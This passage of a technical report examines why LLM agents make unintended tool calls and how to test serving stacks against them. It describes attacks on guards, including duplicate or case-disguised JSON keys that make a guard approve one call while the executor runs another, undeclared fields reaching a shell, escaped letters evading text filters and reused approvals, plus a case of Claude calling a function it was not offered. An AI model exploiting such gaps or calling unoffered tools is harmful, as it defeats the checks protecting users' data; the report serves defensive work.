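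If the model spells out the sample's markers in ordinary tokens, the scanner finds no marker, but the text then goes to a lexer, a component that searches text for known strings. vLLM's lexer holds back part of a marker until more text arrives, in case the rest follows. The engine's settings let a format match markers by id "rather than (or in addition to) text", according to vLLM. Ticket 4821 would be protected only if the format matched markers by id alone. A developer can check which applies by giving the parser a reply that spells out a complete sample in ordinary tokens.

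The engine also has to match the token ids to the decoded text, which sometimes arrives late. A comment in the scanner's code gives the example of a reply that mentions the marker in prose before making a genuine call. If the ids and text don't line up, the code treats the last matching string in the new text as the real marker. This works in the comment's example, but the code would pick the wrong string if the mention came after the real marker in the same piece of text.

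Some models have no marker id to look for. Llama 3.2 models, for example, produce no token to show where a Python-style call begins or ends, according to vLLM's list of limitations. Other models do have dedicated tool-call markers, and Zhan and colleagues list those for Qwen3, Seed-OSS and DeepSeek, each with its own spelling.

Id matching also fails if the model copies the sample's marker as a control token. Nameless tokenisation should make this less likely, because the model then receives the marker as ordinary tokens and can copy it in that form. Yang and colleagues tested that method without tools, so their results don't show how many unintended calls it would prevent when combined with id matching.

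### Constraining what the model can write

Constrained decoding prevents malformed calls as the model generates them. The developer supplies a grammar, usually built from the tools' schemas. Before the model generates each token, the serving engine excludes every token that would break the grammar. If the grammar allows only three tool names, the model can't output any other name in a tool call.

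Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, tested grammar-constrained output on nine small local models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The grammar required a JSON object whose "name" field contained the name of an available tool. On a single step, each model produced a valid call in all 8 trials. In a longer task without a grammar, where the prompt described the tools and the models wrote calls as text, the average share of valid calls ranged from 34 to 100 per cent.

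When the grammar forced a call on every turn, the weaker models never finished, because they couldn't write a final answer. Some episodes ran for 600 to 900 turns, and the smallest Qwen model had reached 869 when Tang and Zheng stopped it.

Forcing a call can also cause the unintended calls that this defence should prevent. If the user asks for a summary and the grammar permits only calls, the help-desk agent has to do something to a ticket. A harmless tool for replying to the user would let the agent give the summary instead.

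In vLLM, the `tool_choice` setting determines whether the model may, must or can't call a tool. The table lists the rules from vLLM's documentation and their likely effect on the manual-page summary.

| `tool_choice` | Constraint on the reply | Effect on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| A named tool | Valid arguments for that tool | The user gets a call to that tool instead |
| `required` | At least one valid call | The user gets some call instead |
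| `auto`, no strict tools | None | The parser may extract the quoted call |
| `auto`, at least one strict tool | Valid arguments in any call, if the parser supports it | The quoted call is already valid, so it can still run |
| `none` | No calls reach the application | Ticket 4821 is safe |

Even where vLLM enforces the grammar, its documentation promises "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one".

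Setting `tool_choice` to `none` for a request that needs no tools is a simple way to stop the quoted call. According to its source code, however, vLLM runs its newer parsers even under this setting, discards any calls they find and returns the remaining text, so the summary could lose the sample it was quoting. With its older parsers, it returns the whole reply.

A grammar can let the model respond without calling a tool. XGrammar's *Tool Calling and Reasoning* describes a format that covers reasoning, plain text and tool calls, so the model can write prose but must follow the rules when it starts a call. The manual's sample call also follows those rules, so the parser can still treat a quotation of it as a real call. llama.cpp's generic mode protects quotations better because it puts prose in a separate field that the parser doesn't search for calls.

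Developers can also lose the constraint without noticing. According to NVIDIA, a Dynamo parser that doesn't support these grammars still accepts the request but falls back to its usual best-effort method. The application gets no error about the missing grammar.

Some online services limit how many tools a grammar can cover. In February 2026, Piotr Czapla of the research company Answer.AI reported in *The unauthorized tool call problem* that Anthropic's strict mode allowed at most 20 strict tools and 24 optional parameters. Preparing the grammar took about half a minute for one tool and a minute for 15, and with 15 tools replies also took twice as long. Changing the tools meant preparing the grammar again, which is awkward for an agent that offers different tools on different turns.

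### Rejecting broken calls instead of repairing them

When a reply contains a malformed tool call, the software can repair or reject it. Repair can change what the call does. For example, if the reply is cut off halfway through ticket number 4821, closing the brackets produces a call for ticket 48.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, found this kind of error in a widely used library. They cut the arguments of a call at ten points and gave the pieces to six parsers. When the cut fell inside the number 12, the parser in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, closed the object and returned 1. Another framework passed the broken text on as a string. Strict Python and Go parsers rejected it. A lost connection or a length limit can cut a reply at the same place, so this fault can occur without an attacker.

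Streaming can even produce a value that appears nowhere in the reply. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested vLLM's parser for Python-style calls on a call that set the same argument twice, first to `report.pdf` and then to `../secrets.env`. When the parser read the whole reply at once, it kept the second path. When streaming, it had already sent the ten characters of `report.pdf` by the time the second path replaced it, so it skipped the first ten characters of the new path and sent only the last four, producing `report.pdf.env`. No model in their tests wrote an argument twice in this way, so the example is not evidence of how often this failure occurs.

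Rejecting an incomplete call avoids both errors. vLLM's newer parsers remove a call that a length limit has cut short and return the rest of the text. In the help-desk system, rejection would stop a truncated sample or one with dots in place of its arguments, but the complete sample would still pass.

Strict parsers also miss genuine calls. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how vLLM sometimes failed to parse a syntactically correct call from Kimi K2 because the parser was too strict about the call's ID. Often, a malformed conversation history had misled the model. A strict parser should therefore report the reason for a rejection to the agent, so that the model can try again and the developer can find the fault.

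Tang and Zheng describe a case in which that reason was lost. Ollama rejected every request that offered tools to Phi-3 or Gemma-3 and returned an error message explaining that those models didn't support tools. The agent's software retried, gave up and saved a generic error as if the model had written it. Anyone who analysed the saved conversation would conclude that the models had failed to call a tool, although neither had received the request. llama.cpp ran the same models without this error.

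### Checking the tool's name

The software should also check that the name in each call is on the list of tools it offered the model on that turn. Checking only that a function with that name exists isn't enough, because a program usually contains many functions that the model should not be able to call.

Czapla noticed the problem when Claude 4.5 successfully called a function it had not been offered. To reproduce it, Czapla gave Claude Opus 4.6 one tool, read_url, which fetches a web page. The program also contained a function named read_secret, which was not offered as a tool. Czapla turned off the library's name check, told the model it could use read_secret, and asked it to run the function. The model made the call and the function ran.

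Small changes to the wording reversed the result. When the first message ended with an exclamation mark, the model replied that it had no such tool. When Czapla then changed the code library's name in that message, the model called the function again. A developer who tried only a few prompts could easily conclude that the model always calls only the tools on its list.

The repair that Czapla proposes is one line of code:

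`if tool_name not in tool_spec: tool_name = ''`

A call with an empty name matches no function, so the application can handle it as an error. vLLM's newer engine can similarly reject calls to tools that are missing from the request, but this option is off by default.

The name check lets the manual's sample call through if delete_ticket is on the help-desk agent's list. The check is much more useful if the developer shortens the list to suit the request. Summarising a page, for example, may require reading tickets but not deleting them. If delete_ticket is off the list for that turn, the check stops the quoted call, however the markers reached the parser.

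### Validating the arguments

A schema check confirms that a call has the right fields and that each has the right type. The manual's sample passes because its ticket number is a single whole number.

Checks against real data can catch more unintended calls. In one of Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's experiments, the guard checked that the user owned the reservation in each cancellation. The airline tool, which came from τ-bench, checked only that the reservation existed. A similar ownership rule in the help-desk system would protect ticket 4821 unless it belonged to the user who asked for the summary. The manual's author can also help by printing a ticket number that the system never issues.

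Many schemas also accept fields they don't declare, because JSON Schema, the standard format for these descriptions, allows them by default. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz examined 5,778 tools on 106 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Every schema accepted undeclared fields at its top level. An attacker can exploit an undeclared field that the guard ignores. In one attack on a data-analysis tool, the guard searched one declared field for dangerous characters and approved the call. Another component then forwarded an undeclared field to the tool, which inserted it into a shell command.

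Models can accidentally add fields that a tool's schema doesn't define, as Ronacher found when recent Claude models made up fields in file edits. Setting `additionalProperties` to false makes the schema reject them. vLLM recommends this setting for strict tools. It also advises developers to mark every field as required and allow null where a value is optional, so that the model has to fill every field with either a value or null.

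### Asking for approval

User approval is the most direct protection for ticket 4821, because the user can compare the call with the original request. Someone who asked for a summary and sees "Delete ticket 4821?" will probably refuse. This only works if the question appears every time, so an earlier "allow always" should not cover deletions.

Frequent approval requests encourage people to approve without reading, so a developer should reserve them for actions that are hard to undo. Reading a ticket needs no approval, and deleting one might not either if the system keeps deleted tickets for a month and anyone can restore them.

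The wording of the confirmation prompt also matters. A ticket number means little to most users, but the ticket's title would show them what they are about to lose. If the prompt also displayed the part of the reply that produced the call, the user could see that the call came from a quotation.

Approval protects the user only if the approved call is the one that runs. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cite an attack called Loopjacking, which reuses a person's approval for a different action. It works when the approval prompt leaves out part of the request or the call changes after review. The prompt can also mislead even if the call doesn't change, because it shows how one parser read the call, and the tool may parse it differently. Displaying the raw text is a poor remedy, since people easily overlook a repeated field or an escaped letter.

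### When the guard and the executor read different calls

Model APIs often return a tool call's arguments as a JSON string. The agent's framework, the guard and the executor may each use a different parser to read it. The JSON standard recommends unique field names within an object but doesn't specify how a parser should handle duplicates. JavaScript's `JSON.parse` keeps the last value, while some other parsers keep the first or reject the text.

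The table applies patterns from Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's study to the help-desk tool. In the last row, the tool's schema has an optional field, "permanent", that defaults to false.

| Arguments | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| `{"ticket_id": 1007, "ticket_id": 4821}` | Ticket 1007 | Ticket 4821 |
| `{"ticket_id": 4821, "Ticket_ID": 1007}` | Ticket 4821, because capitals matter | Ticket 1007, because they don't and the last match counts |
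| `{"ticket_id": "4821"}` | The number 4821 | An error, because the value is text |
| `{"ticket_id": 4821}` | "permanent" is false | "permanent" has no value |

A guard that reads 1007 could approve deleting the user's own ticket while the executor deletes ticket 4821. In the airline version of this attack, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz used two spellings of the reservation field's name. The guard ignored capitalisation and approved cancelling the user's reservation. The executor, which required the exact name, cancelled another customer's reservation and refunded its $1,203 price. The audit log recorded only the call that the guard had approved.

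One study tested how often parsers return different values for the same key (field name). It compared 11 deployed parsers on 22 inputs with repeated or disguised keys. A disguised key differs from the real one only in capitalisation or by an invisible null character at the end. Of the 55 pairs of parsers, 43 returned different values for the key on at least one input.

That figure describes how many pairs can disagree, and all 22 inputs were deliberately awkward. No pair disagreed on the ordinary control inputs. Two official MCP libraries also differed on 21 of 22 inputs with unusual types of value, with one accepting the input and the other rejecting it. But most of those inputs were integers too large for 64 bits, so the test largely measured the same difference repeatedly.

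Replacing a faulty parser can also introduce a similar fault. The Go MCP library used to ignore case in field names, so a guard could approve a different call from the one the library ran. Its developers replaced the parser, but the new one ignored a null character at the end of a field name. A later version of the new parser fixed this.

### Disagreements without an attacker

Omitted default values are the clearest example of how components can disagree about a call without an attacker being involved. In November 2026, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected tool calls from six commercial models, and one of the tools had an optional field. Five of the models left that field out in all 40 of their calls. Any component that filled in the default then had a different call from one that didn't.

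Whether this matters depends on the tool. Suppose the help-desk guard fills in a missing "permanent" field as false and approves the deletion because it can be undone. If the executor receives the original text and its code treats the missing field as true, it will delete the ticket permanently. OpenAI's strict mode avoided this problem in the study because its calls always included every field.

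Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's survey of MCP servers suggests that many real tools are open to this kind of error. It covered 4,693 distinct schemas. For 558 of them (11.9 per cent), on 64 servers, different components produced different arguments or verdicts. In 541 of these cases, the arguments depended on whether a component filled in defaults. In the other 17, the validators disagreed about whether the schema itself was valid. The survey didn't run the tools, so it doesn't show how many of these differences would change what a tool does.

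An attacker probably has to rewrite the call on its way to the guard to get repeated or disguised keys into it. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave ten models a document that contained such keys and asked them to copy its values exactly. None of the models put a repeated or disguised key into the call. For seven of the ten, however, the online service parsed the call before returning it, which would have hidden an exact repeat.

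The models behaved differently when an argument was itself JSON text, such as a settings file to save. They copied repeated keys in 81 of 86 calls and keys that differed only in capitalisation in 82 of 84. When the researchers passed those 82 calls through a Python guard and a Go executor, the two programs interpreted all of them differently. The document in this test was hostile, but a real settings file might contain both "mode" and "Mode" by mistake, and an agent that copied it faithfully could cause the same mismatch.

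### Parsing each call once

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's remedy is to give the guard and the executor the same parsed call. It works as follows:

1. Wait until the arguments are complete.
2. Parse them once, including any argument that the operator has marked as JSON text.
3. Keep only the fields in the approved schema, at every level, and fill in their default values.
4. Let the guard check the resulting object.
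5. Hand that object to the executor, which runs it without returning to the original text.
6. Log the call that ran.

If the guard and executor are in the same program, step 5 only requires the guard to pass the object to the executor. If a network separates them, the guard has to turn the object back into text, using a standard form with each key once and no unnecessary escapes, so that every parser should read it the same way. The guard also seals the text and the call's ID with a secret key that it shares with the executor. The executor checks the seal before it parses anything.

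The ID is part of the seal because one reply can contain several calls. In another experiment, a reply contained a call to read a file and a call to delete one. The guard approved calls by their position in the list, while the executor looked them up by ID. When the researchers swapped, removed or repeated the IDs, or changed the order of the results, the deletion ran despite the guard's denial in 10 of 18 runs without the remedy and in none with it.

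Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz also compared the remedy with simpler defences. The table shows how many test inputs still caused the executor to run a call the guard had not approved.

| Defence | Repeated key | Null character after a key | Escaped letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Strict schema validation | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Compare two Python parsers, one keeping the first copy and one the last | 0 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
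| Compare a Python parser with a Go parser | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Parse once at the guard, but forward the original text | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Parse once and share the result | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |

Strict validation failed because the guard's parse of each call was valid, but the executor then parsed the original text separately and produced a different call. Forwarding the original text after a single check failed for the same reason.

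Comparing two parsers reveals a problem only if they interpret the input differently. Both Python parsers treated a key containing a null character as a separate key, so comparing them did not reveal the attack. The Go parser detected that attack but ignored capitalisation, as did the guard in the airline attack, so comparing that guard with the Go parser did not reveal the disguised reservation field.

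The call named the file `credenti\u0061ls.txt`, in which `\u0061` is an escaped letter a. The escaped letter got past both comparisons because every JSON parser in the test decoded it correctly. Only the guard's text search missed it, because it looked for the word "credentials" in the raw text.

A larger test used 7,412 crafted inputs. With a Python executor and a guard that kept the first copy of a repeated key, 361 inputs ran the attacker's action with no defence, and 352 still did under strict validation. With the shared parse, no input ran the attacker's action on any of the six guard and executor pairs. The shared parse blocked none of the 1,120 harmless calls that the researchers had collected from models, and filled in a missing default in 200 of them.

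Leaving out part of the method reopened some of these gaps.

| Part left out | What got through |
|---|---|
| Removing undeclared fields | 48 of 7,412 inputs |
| Removing undeclared fields below the top level | 48 of 7,412 nested inputs |
| Parsing JSON text inside an argument | Up to 148 of 7,412 inputs, depending on the executor |
| The seal | Repeated keys added in transit, on five of six executors |

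The JSON text rule may be the hardest to apply because it depends on schemas that mark which arguments contain JSON text, and none of the schemas in the survey did. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found 24 tools that mentioned JSON text only in their written descriptions, so an operator would have to find such arguments by hand. Their version also doesn't check types or handle schemas that offer alternative sets of fields, so it needs an ordinary validator as well.

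Parsing the call only once would not stop the quoted sample from deleting ticket 4821. The guard and the executor would interpret the call the same way, but the deletion would go ahead unless the guard rejected it for another reason.

### Changes on the way to the program

A shell command can still change after the executor has accepted it, because a wrapper and the shell may each parse it again. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* measured this in 47,828 shell calls from a company's everyday work with coding agents. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0 per cent of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text, with no attacker involved. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7 per cent of cases.

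Adding more quotation marks or escapes often only means that the next parser changes the command instead. In a test with 30 deliberately introduced faults, putting new quotation marks around every argument fixed only 3. Researchers first measure which component changes the command, and their repair tool, INTACT, then sends the text past that component in a form it doesn't parse. For Claude Code, INTACT saves the command in a file and has the shell read it.

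If no safe form exists, INTACT blocks the call. The Windows command prompt, for instance, ends a command at its first line break, so it would run only the first line of a multi-line script. INTACT returns a message explaining what it didn't run and why, so the agent can choose another method. On the paper's benchmark, this approach recovered 79.2 per cent of the failures in which a command had changed.

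## How updates introduce these errors and how to test for them

An agent that handles the help-desk manual safely today could delete ticket 4821 after an update, even if the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same. Other software processes the text before and after the model does, and a new version of any of that software can change which characters count as a tool call.

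### Changes that leave the weights alone

Tokeniser files can change after a model's release. Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* corrects the rule that splits text into rough words in the Hugging Face files for Mistral Small 3.1. The old rule matched contraction endings, such as the 't in "can't", in capitals as well as lower case, so it split 'The' after the T when the word was in single quotation marks.

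| | Tokens | Ids |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | ' + T + he + ' | 1039, 1084, 1268, 1039 |
| After the correction | ' + The + ' | 1039, 1784, 1039 |

Mistral AI found differences in less than 1 per cent of tokens. Both versions decode to the same text without an error, so the only signs an operator notices might be slightly worse answers or a router starting to send a few messages elsewhere.

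The library that loads the files can also change the result. According to Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 5.0.0*, the library now chooses its tokeniser code automatically from the available files and installed packages, so installing a package could switch a model to different code. An earlier patch release fixed some Mistral tokenisers but was itself faulty. In release notes reproduced by CodSpeed, the developers apologised, withdrew it and said their automated tests had missed the fault ("our CIs just did not catch it").

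A token's special flag determines whether the decoder deletes it. In *Remove `tool_call` from special tokens*, mgrella asked a Llama 3 model tuned for tool use which tags it used for function calls. Because the tags were flagged as special, the answer contained two empty pairs of quotation marks where they should have been. An operator would see gaps like these, or calls that arrive as bare JSON without their markers. The maintainer refused to remove the token from the special list because it had to stay whole in the input. Switching the flag off while keeping the token whole, as Qwen3 does, can fix missed calls, but `split_special_tokens` then no longer applies to the marker.

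Changing a normaliser can have tiny or drastic effects. *Delta Tokenizer* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) compared the fast tokeniser Gigatoken with Hugging Face's on 3.8 billion web documents, using eleven models' tokenisers. The ids differed in 558 of 41.8 billion comparisons. Zhang and Cao had kept 554 of these cases and traced each to a rare character that Gigatoken handled under a newer version of Unicode. No operator would notice differences this rare. But if an update added NFKC, the full-width sample in the Japanese manual would change from ordinary text to live markers, and the operator might see deletions after requests involving Japanese pages.

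A new serving engine can come with a different tokeniser. Agents resend the whole conversation on every turn, so some tokenisers save time by keeping the old ids and encoding only the new text. If the old text ends in "pipe" and the new text begins with "line", encoding everything again may give one token for "pipeline", while simple reuse leaves two. New text can also complete a marker that a full encoding would recognise but simple reuse might miss. Zhang and Cao found that fastokens, which reuses earlier work without checking the join, returned different ids for 78 of 279 replayed requests. Those requests were raw text, whereas in a chat the template's markers separate most messages. The likely symptoms are slower replies, because the engine finds saved work by token id, and answers that change when a session moves to another server.

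A change to Ollama's output parser provides a rare documented case of unintended calls. Some models repeat an earlier call when they describe its result. In Ollama's example, a model calls a weather tool for Sydney, explains what it is doing and prints the same JSON again. The parser used before May 2025 returned two calls, and its replacement returns one. With the old parser, the tool would have run twice, which is harmless for a weather report but not for a payment.

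The same update may have caused the opposite error for some people. In *Ollama Now Supports Streaming Text Responses with Tools*, a discussion about the home-automation program Home Assistant, one user reported seeing raw tool-call text in replies after upgrading, while another had no trouble. The first user later got proper answers by voice but not by text, and the cause isn't clear. According to a proposed fix for vLLM, a similar error occurred with Google's Gemma 4 because the parser searched for a fixed spelling of the tool-call marker, but the tokeniser decoded the marker differently. The whole call therefore reached the user as text.

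A gateway passes requests between the agent and the serving engine, and may parse replies again. NVIDIA lists a fallback parser in Dynamo that uses no start or end markers, but recommends a model-specific one for production. Client libraries can also parse replies. adk_model's *tool_call_parser.rs* converts tool-call tags in returned text into real function calls, whichever engine sent the text. An engine with no parser would return the manual's quoted sample as text, but once a developer added this library, the sample would become a call. The operator would then find a deletion in the agent's log and no matching call in the engine's log.

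### The Kimi K2 case

The chat template is the remaining part. Its effect can change even when nobody edits it, because the engine chooses which values to pass to the template. This was the main cause of a failure that vLLM describes in its account of debugging Moonshot's Kimi K2. An engineer sent about 4,000 requests from Moonshot's benchmark to vLLM 0.11.0, expecting results close to those of Moonshot's online service.

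| | Moonshot's service | vLLM before the fixes | vLLM after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls triggered | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Calls that passed validation | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Calls that failed validation | 0 | 30 | 318 |

The account's text gives slightly different final figures, with 971 valid calls and 316 failures. There were three causes:

1. The prompt stopped after the user's message. Kimi's template needed an option that adds the opening of the assistant's turn. As a security measure, vLLM passes only options that a template function declares by name, and Kimi's accepted this one through a catch-all argument. vLLM dropped it without an error, and the model continued the conversation as plain text.
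2. Some earlier messages contained a call and no text. vLLM turned the empty text into a list, and the template printed the list's source code in the prompt.
3. The parser expected call IDs such as "functions.search:2". When the model wrote "search:2", the parser raised an error and discarded a valid call.

The engineer found the first cause by running the template outside vLLM and sending the finished string to a lower-level endpoint, which fixed most of the failures. The fault occurred only when vLLM filled in the template, so a test of the template alone would have passed. Kimi's developers declared the missing option and made the template handle lists.

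The third cause often began when the conversation history contained an ID from another system and the model imitated it. Moonshot's service renames old IDs before the model reads them. Anyone who moved from that service to vLLM kept the same model but lost the renaming step. This is another way that changing gateways can alter results.

Nearly all the damage was missed calls, but the repair also exposed more unwanted ones. Failed validations rose from 12 to 24 per cent of triggered calls. Some of the failed calls requested tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this by constraining what the model can write. The account also reports a precision of 81.96 per cent, which means the benchmark expected no call in about 18 per cent of the cases where the model triggered one. That figure doesn't distinguish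 calls caused by misread text from calls the model decided to make.

### The same request in four engines

Tang and Zheng sent the same request, with tools attached, to four serving engines in their default configurations. They tested four models on Ollama and llama.cpp, but only two of them on vLLM and SGLang.

| Model | Ollama | llama.cpp | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | Call as text | Call as text | Refused | Call as text |
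| Llama-3.2-3B | Parsed call | Parsed call | Not tested | Not tested |
| Phi-3-mini | Refused | Text | Refused | Text |
| Gemma-3-270m | Refused | Text | Not tested | Not tested |

vLLM refuses any request with tools until the operator enables automatic tool choice and names a parser. SGLang accepts the request, but leaves calls in the text unless the operator chooses a parser. Tang and Zheng then enabled vLLM's Hermes parser and still got no parsed calls. Phi-3 answered in prose, and Qwen put its call in a Markdown code fence without the markers the parser needed. An agent that searches code fences for leaked calls would have run it, so moving that agent between engines could change which text triggers a tool.

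In Wang and Sang's September 2026 study, a Qwen2.5-Coder model's template and parser worked only as a matching pair, so updating one without the other would stop every call. On BFCL's simple Python questions, the official score was 0.96 with the matching pair and 0.00 with the general-purpose pair. The server returned no errors in either case, so monitoring failed requests would not have revealed the problem.

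The effect can be even larger during training. In a second experiment, Wang and Sang trained a model twice, changing only the training program's parser. Executed calls rose from 10 to 16,844, but they detected no improvement in the trained model's success on new problems.

These comparisons mostly measure missed calls, because their tasks are meant to produce calls, so researchers notice when none are made. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five engines, with Hugging Face's Transformers as the reference, but used mathematics, science, factual and coding questions. None of this work shows how often an update turns harmless text into a call.

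Bug reports give no rate either, but they show why error logs are a poor substitute for tests. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 255 reports, from four agent projects, of faults in the surrounding software triggered by a particular model response. The largest group (108 reports) involved silent errors, where the agent seemed to work normally but the result was wrong. In 49 reports, the model's output didn't match the format the software required, and developers often fixed this by making parsers more tolerant. These updates could make parsers treat more harmless text as calls. The researchers selected reports that had attracted discussion, so these proportions don't describe all agent bugs.

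### Comparing two versions

A regression test checks that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. A differential test gives two versions the same input and compares the results. Finding unintended calls requires both, because an update would pass a differential test if the old and new versions both deleted ticket 4821.

The test needs a corpus of harmless text in which no message asks for an action. It should be rich in markers and near-markers:

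- manuals with sample calls, including samples with missing closing markers or dots in place of arguments
- source code, chat templates and tool descriptions
- logs of earlier agent sessions
- full-width text, zero-width characters and mixed capitals
- file paths, comments and signatures that begin with a slash

The test should also include some plain messages. Schwartz (2025), in *LangChain and Ollama Make Building Local Tool Calling Agents Easy*, reported that agents built with open models answered "Hello." with nonsensical tool calls. The error may have come from the models themselves, but users would want the test to catch it whatever the cause.

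A second, smaller corpus should contain genuine tool requests whose correct calls are known. Without it, an update that disabled every tool would still pass. Wang and Sang provide a 98-line check of this kind. It sends a standard request, validates the returned tool name and arguments, and then repeats the request with a tool call required.

The developer can then compare the versions at each step.

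| Step | Input to both versions | What to compare | What blocks the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | The same messages | All token ids, and control tokens inside messages | A new control token from message text |
| Router | The same messages | The destination, and its score if it has one | A harmless message newly sent to a tool |
| Output parser | The same stored replies, finished and streamed | Names and arguments of parsed calls | Any new call from harmless text |
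| Whole agent | The same messages, several times each | Calls that reach the executor | Any new call from harmless text |

Testing the parser requires stored replies, like those that Wang and Sang replayed, because a model can write a different reply each time, which would hide the parser's effect. To test how the parser handles markers, the stored replies should include token ids as well as text, since some parsers use both.

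A difference in token ids should be investigated, but it doesn't always justify stopping a release. Mistral AI's correction changed ids on purpose, and a test that used the old Hugging Face files as the reference would have rejected the correct version. If the harmless corpus produces a new tool call, however, the release should wait until a developer has explained and fixed it, because nobody asked for that call.

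The choice of text matters more than how sophisticated the test is. Rocketknight1's *Align tokenizer with mistral-common* includes a short script that encodes one chat with both Hugging Face's tokeniser and Mistral's own. The chat consists of greetings such as "How are you?" The script could catch a wrong template, but it would miss the fault that split 'The', because the chat has no apostrophes.

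Tests also have to use the same code path as the live system. According to a proposed change to vLLM, its offline mode, which runs a model without the server, deletes Gemma 4's tool-call markers by default. An offline test could therefore find no calls, while the live server parsed them normally. For the most obscure faults, the Kimi K2 account recommends inspecting the final token ids that the engine sends to the model.

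Some faults appear only after a program has been running for a while. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *TokTier*, describe a tokenising service that keeps token ids from earlier turns, so a fault may depend on what the service has already processed. Tests that start a fresh program for each message would miss such a fault, while replaying long sessions in their original order is more likely to catch it. TokTier also identifies each tokeniser by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, and never continues a session under a different version. If developers also recorded hashes for the template and parser, they could see which part changed between two test runs.

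### Replaying real traffic with tools disabled

The corpus contains only problems that someone thought of, so the next step is to run the new version on recorded conversations. A stand-in replaces the executor and records each tool call without running it.

The tools must stay in the request, because removing their descriptions would change the prompt, and setting `tool_choice` to `none` would make vLLM discard the calls the test is meant to detect. The stand-in can return the recorded result of a call as long as the new version makes the same call as the old one. Once the new version makes a different call, the recorded result no longer applies, and the rest of that conversation provides little information about the update.

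Recorded traffic contains genuine requests, so a new call isn't necessarily an error. After the Kimi K2 fixes, a replay would have shown around a thousand new calls, many of which vLLM should have detected before. Someone has to read each new call next to the user's message and decide whether the user wanted it. Reviewers should start with calls to destructive tools, and if there are too many others to read, they can check a random sample of them.

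A small part of this check can continue after the release. TokTier re-encodes a random sample of live requests with the reference tokeniser and sets aside any whose tokens differ. A developer could also run the old parser on a sample of live replies and compare its calls with the new parser's.

### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose the replay covers n messages and finds no unintended calls. If each message independently has a probability p of causing one, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

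(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is approximately 3/n.

| Clean samples | Upper bound | Unintended calls still possible per million messages |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a replay of 3,000 messages produces no unintended calls, the result is still compatible with a true rate of 1,000 per million messages, although the rate may be much lower, or zero. If the replay produces one unintended call, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of messages, or 0.16 per cent for 3,000 messages. Rerunning the same messages after fixing the fault doesn't restore the original bound, because the developer has now fitted the software to that sample, so the next test needs new messages.

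The formula assumes independent samples, but turns in the same conversation are not independent. Tang and Zheng found that a small Qwen model produced valid calls on 85 per cent of turns but only 34 per cent when each episode counted equally. One of the eight episodes had repeated valid calls for 41 turns, while the other seven failed within a turn or two. If 3,000 clean turns come from 100 conversations, it is safer to set n at 100, which gives an upper bound of 3 per cent of conversations. Thousands of near-copies of one manual page would add little evidence for the same reason.

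Rare kinds of text need a separate error estimate. If 1 per cent of messages contain markers, a random sample of 3,000 includes only about 30 of them. Even if all 30 are clean, the upper bound on the error rate for messages with markers is about 10 per cent. Random sampling would also be impractical for finding the Unicode differences between Gigatoken and the reference, which occurred about once in 75 million comparisons. A developer who listed the characters that changed between the two Unicode versions could test them all in minutes.

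This is the case for a corpus chosen for difficulty: it finds faults that a random sample would almost never contain. But for the same reason, it can't estimate how often they occur in live traffic. The live rate is the sum, over every kind of message, of two numbers multiplied together:

share of live traffic × probability of an unintended call for that kind of message

A difficult corpus contains whatever mix of messages its author chose, so its rate of unintended calls can differ from the rate in live traffic. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 per cent of marker-rich pages cause an unintended call and other messages never do. A corpus made entirely of such pages gives a rate of 50,000 per million. If one live message in 1,000 contains such a page, the real rate is 50 per million. A corpus can also understate the real rate, because it does not test kinds of message that its author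 left out. The 3/n bound therefore applies to the replay only if the developer drew its conversations at random from recent traffic, and it stops applying when users start doing something new.

A sample can be unrepresentative even if nobody chose it for difficulty. Wang and Sang first used the opening 100 problems of a dataset and found call-like text that the parser had missed in 21 of a mid-sized model's replies. In a random sample of 300, the rate was 30 per 100. Chance could explain some of that difference, but testers can calculate how much chance might have affected the result only for the random sample.
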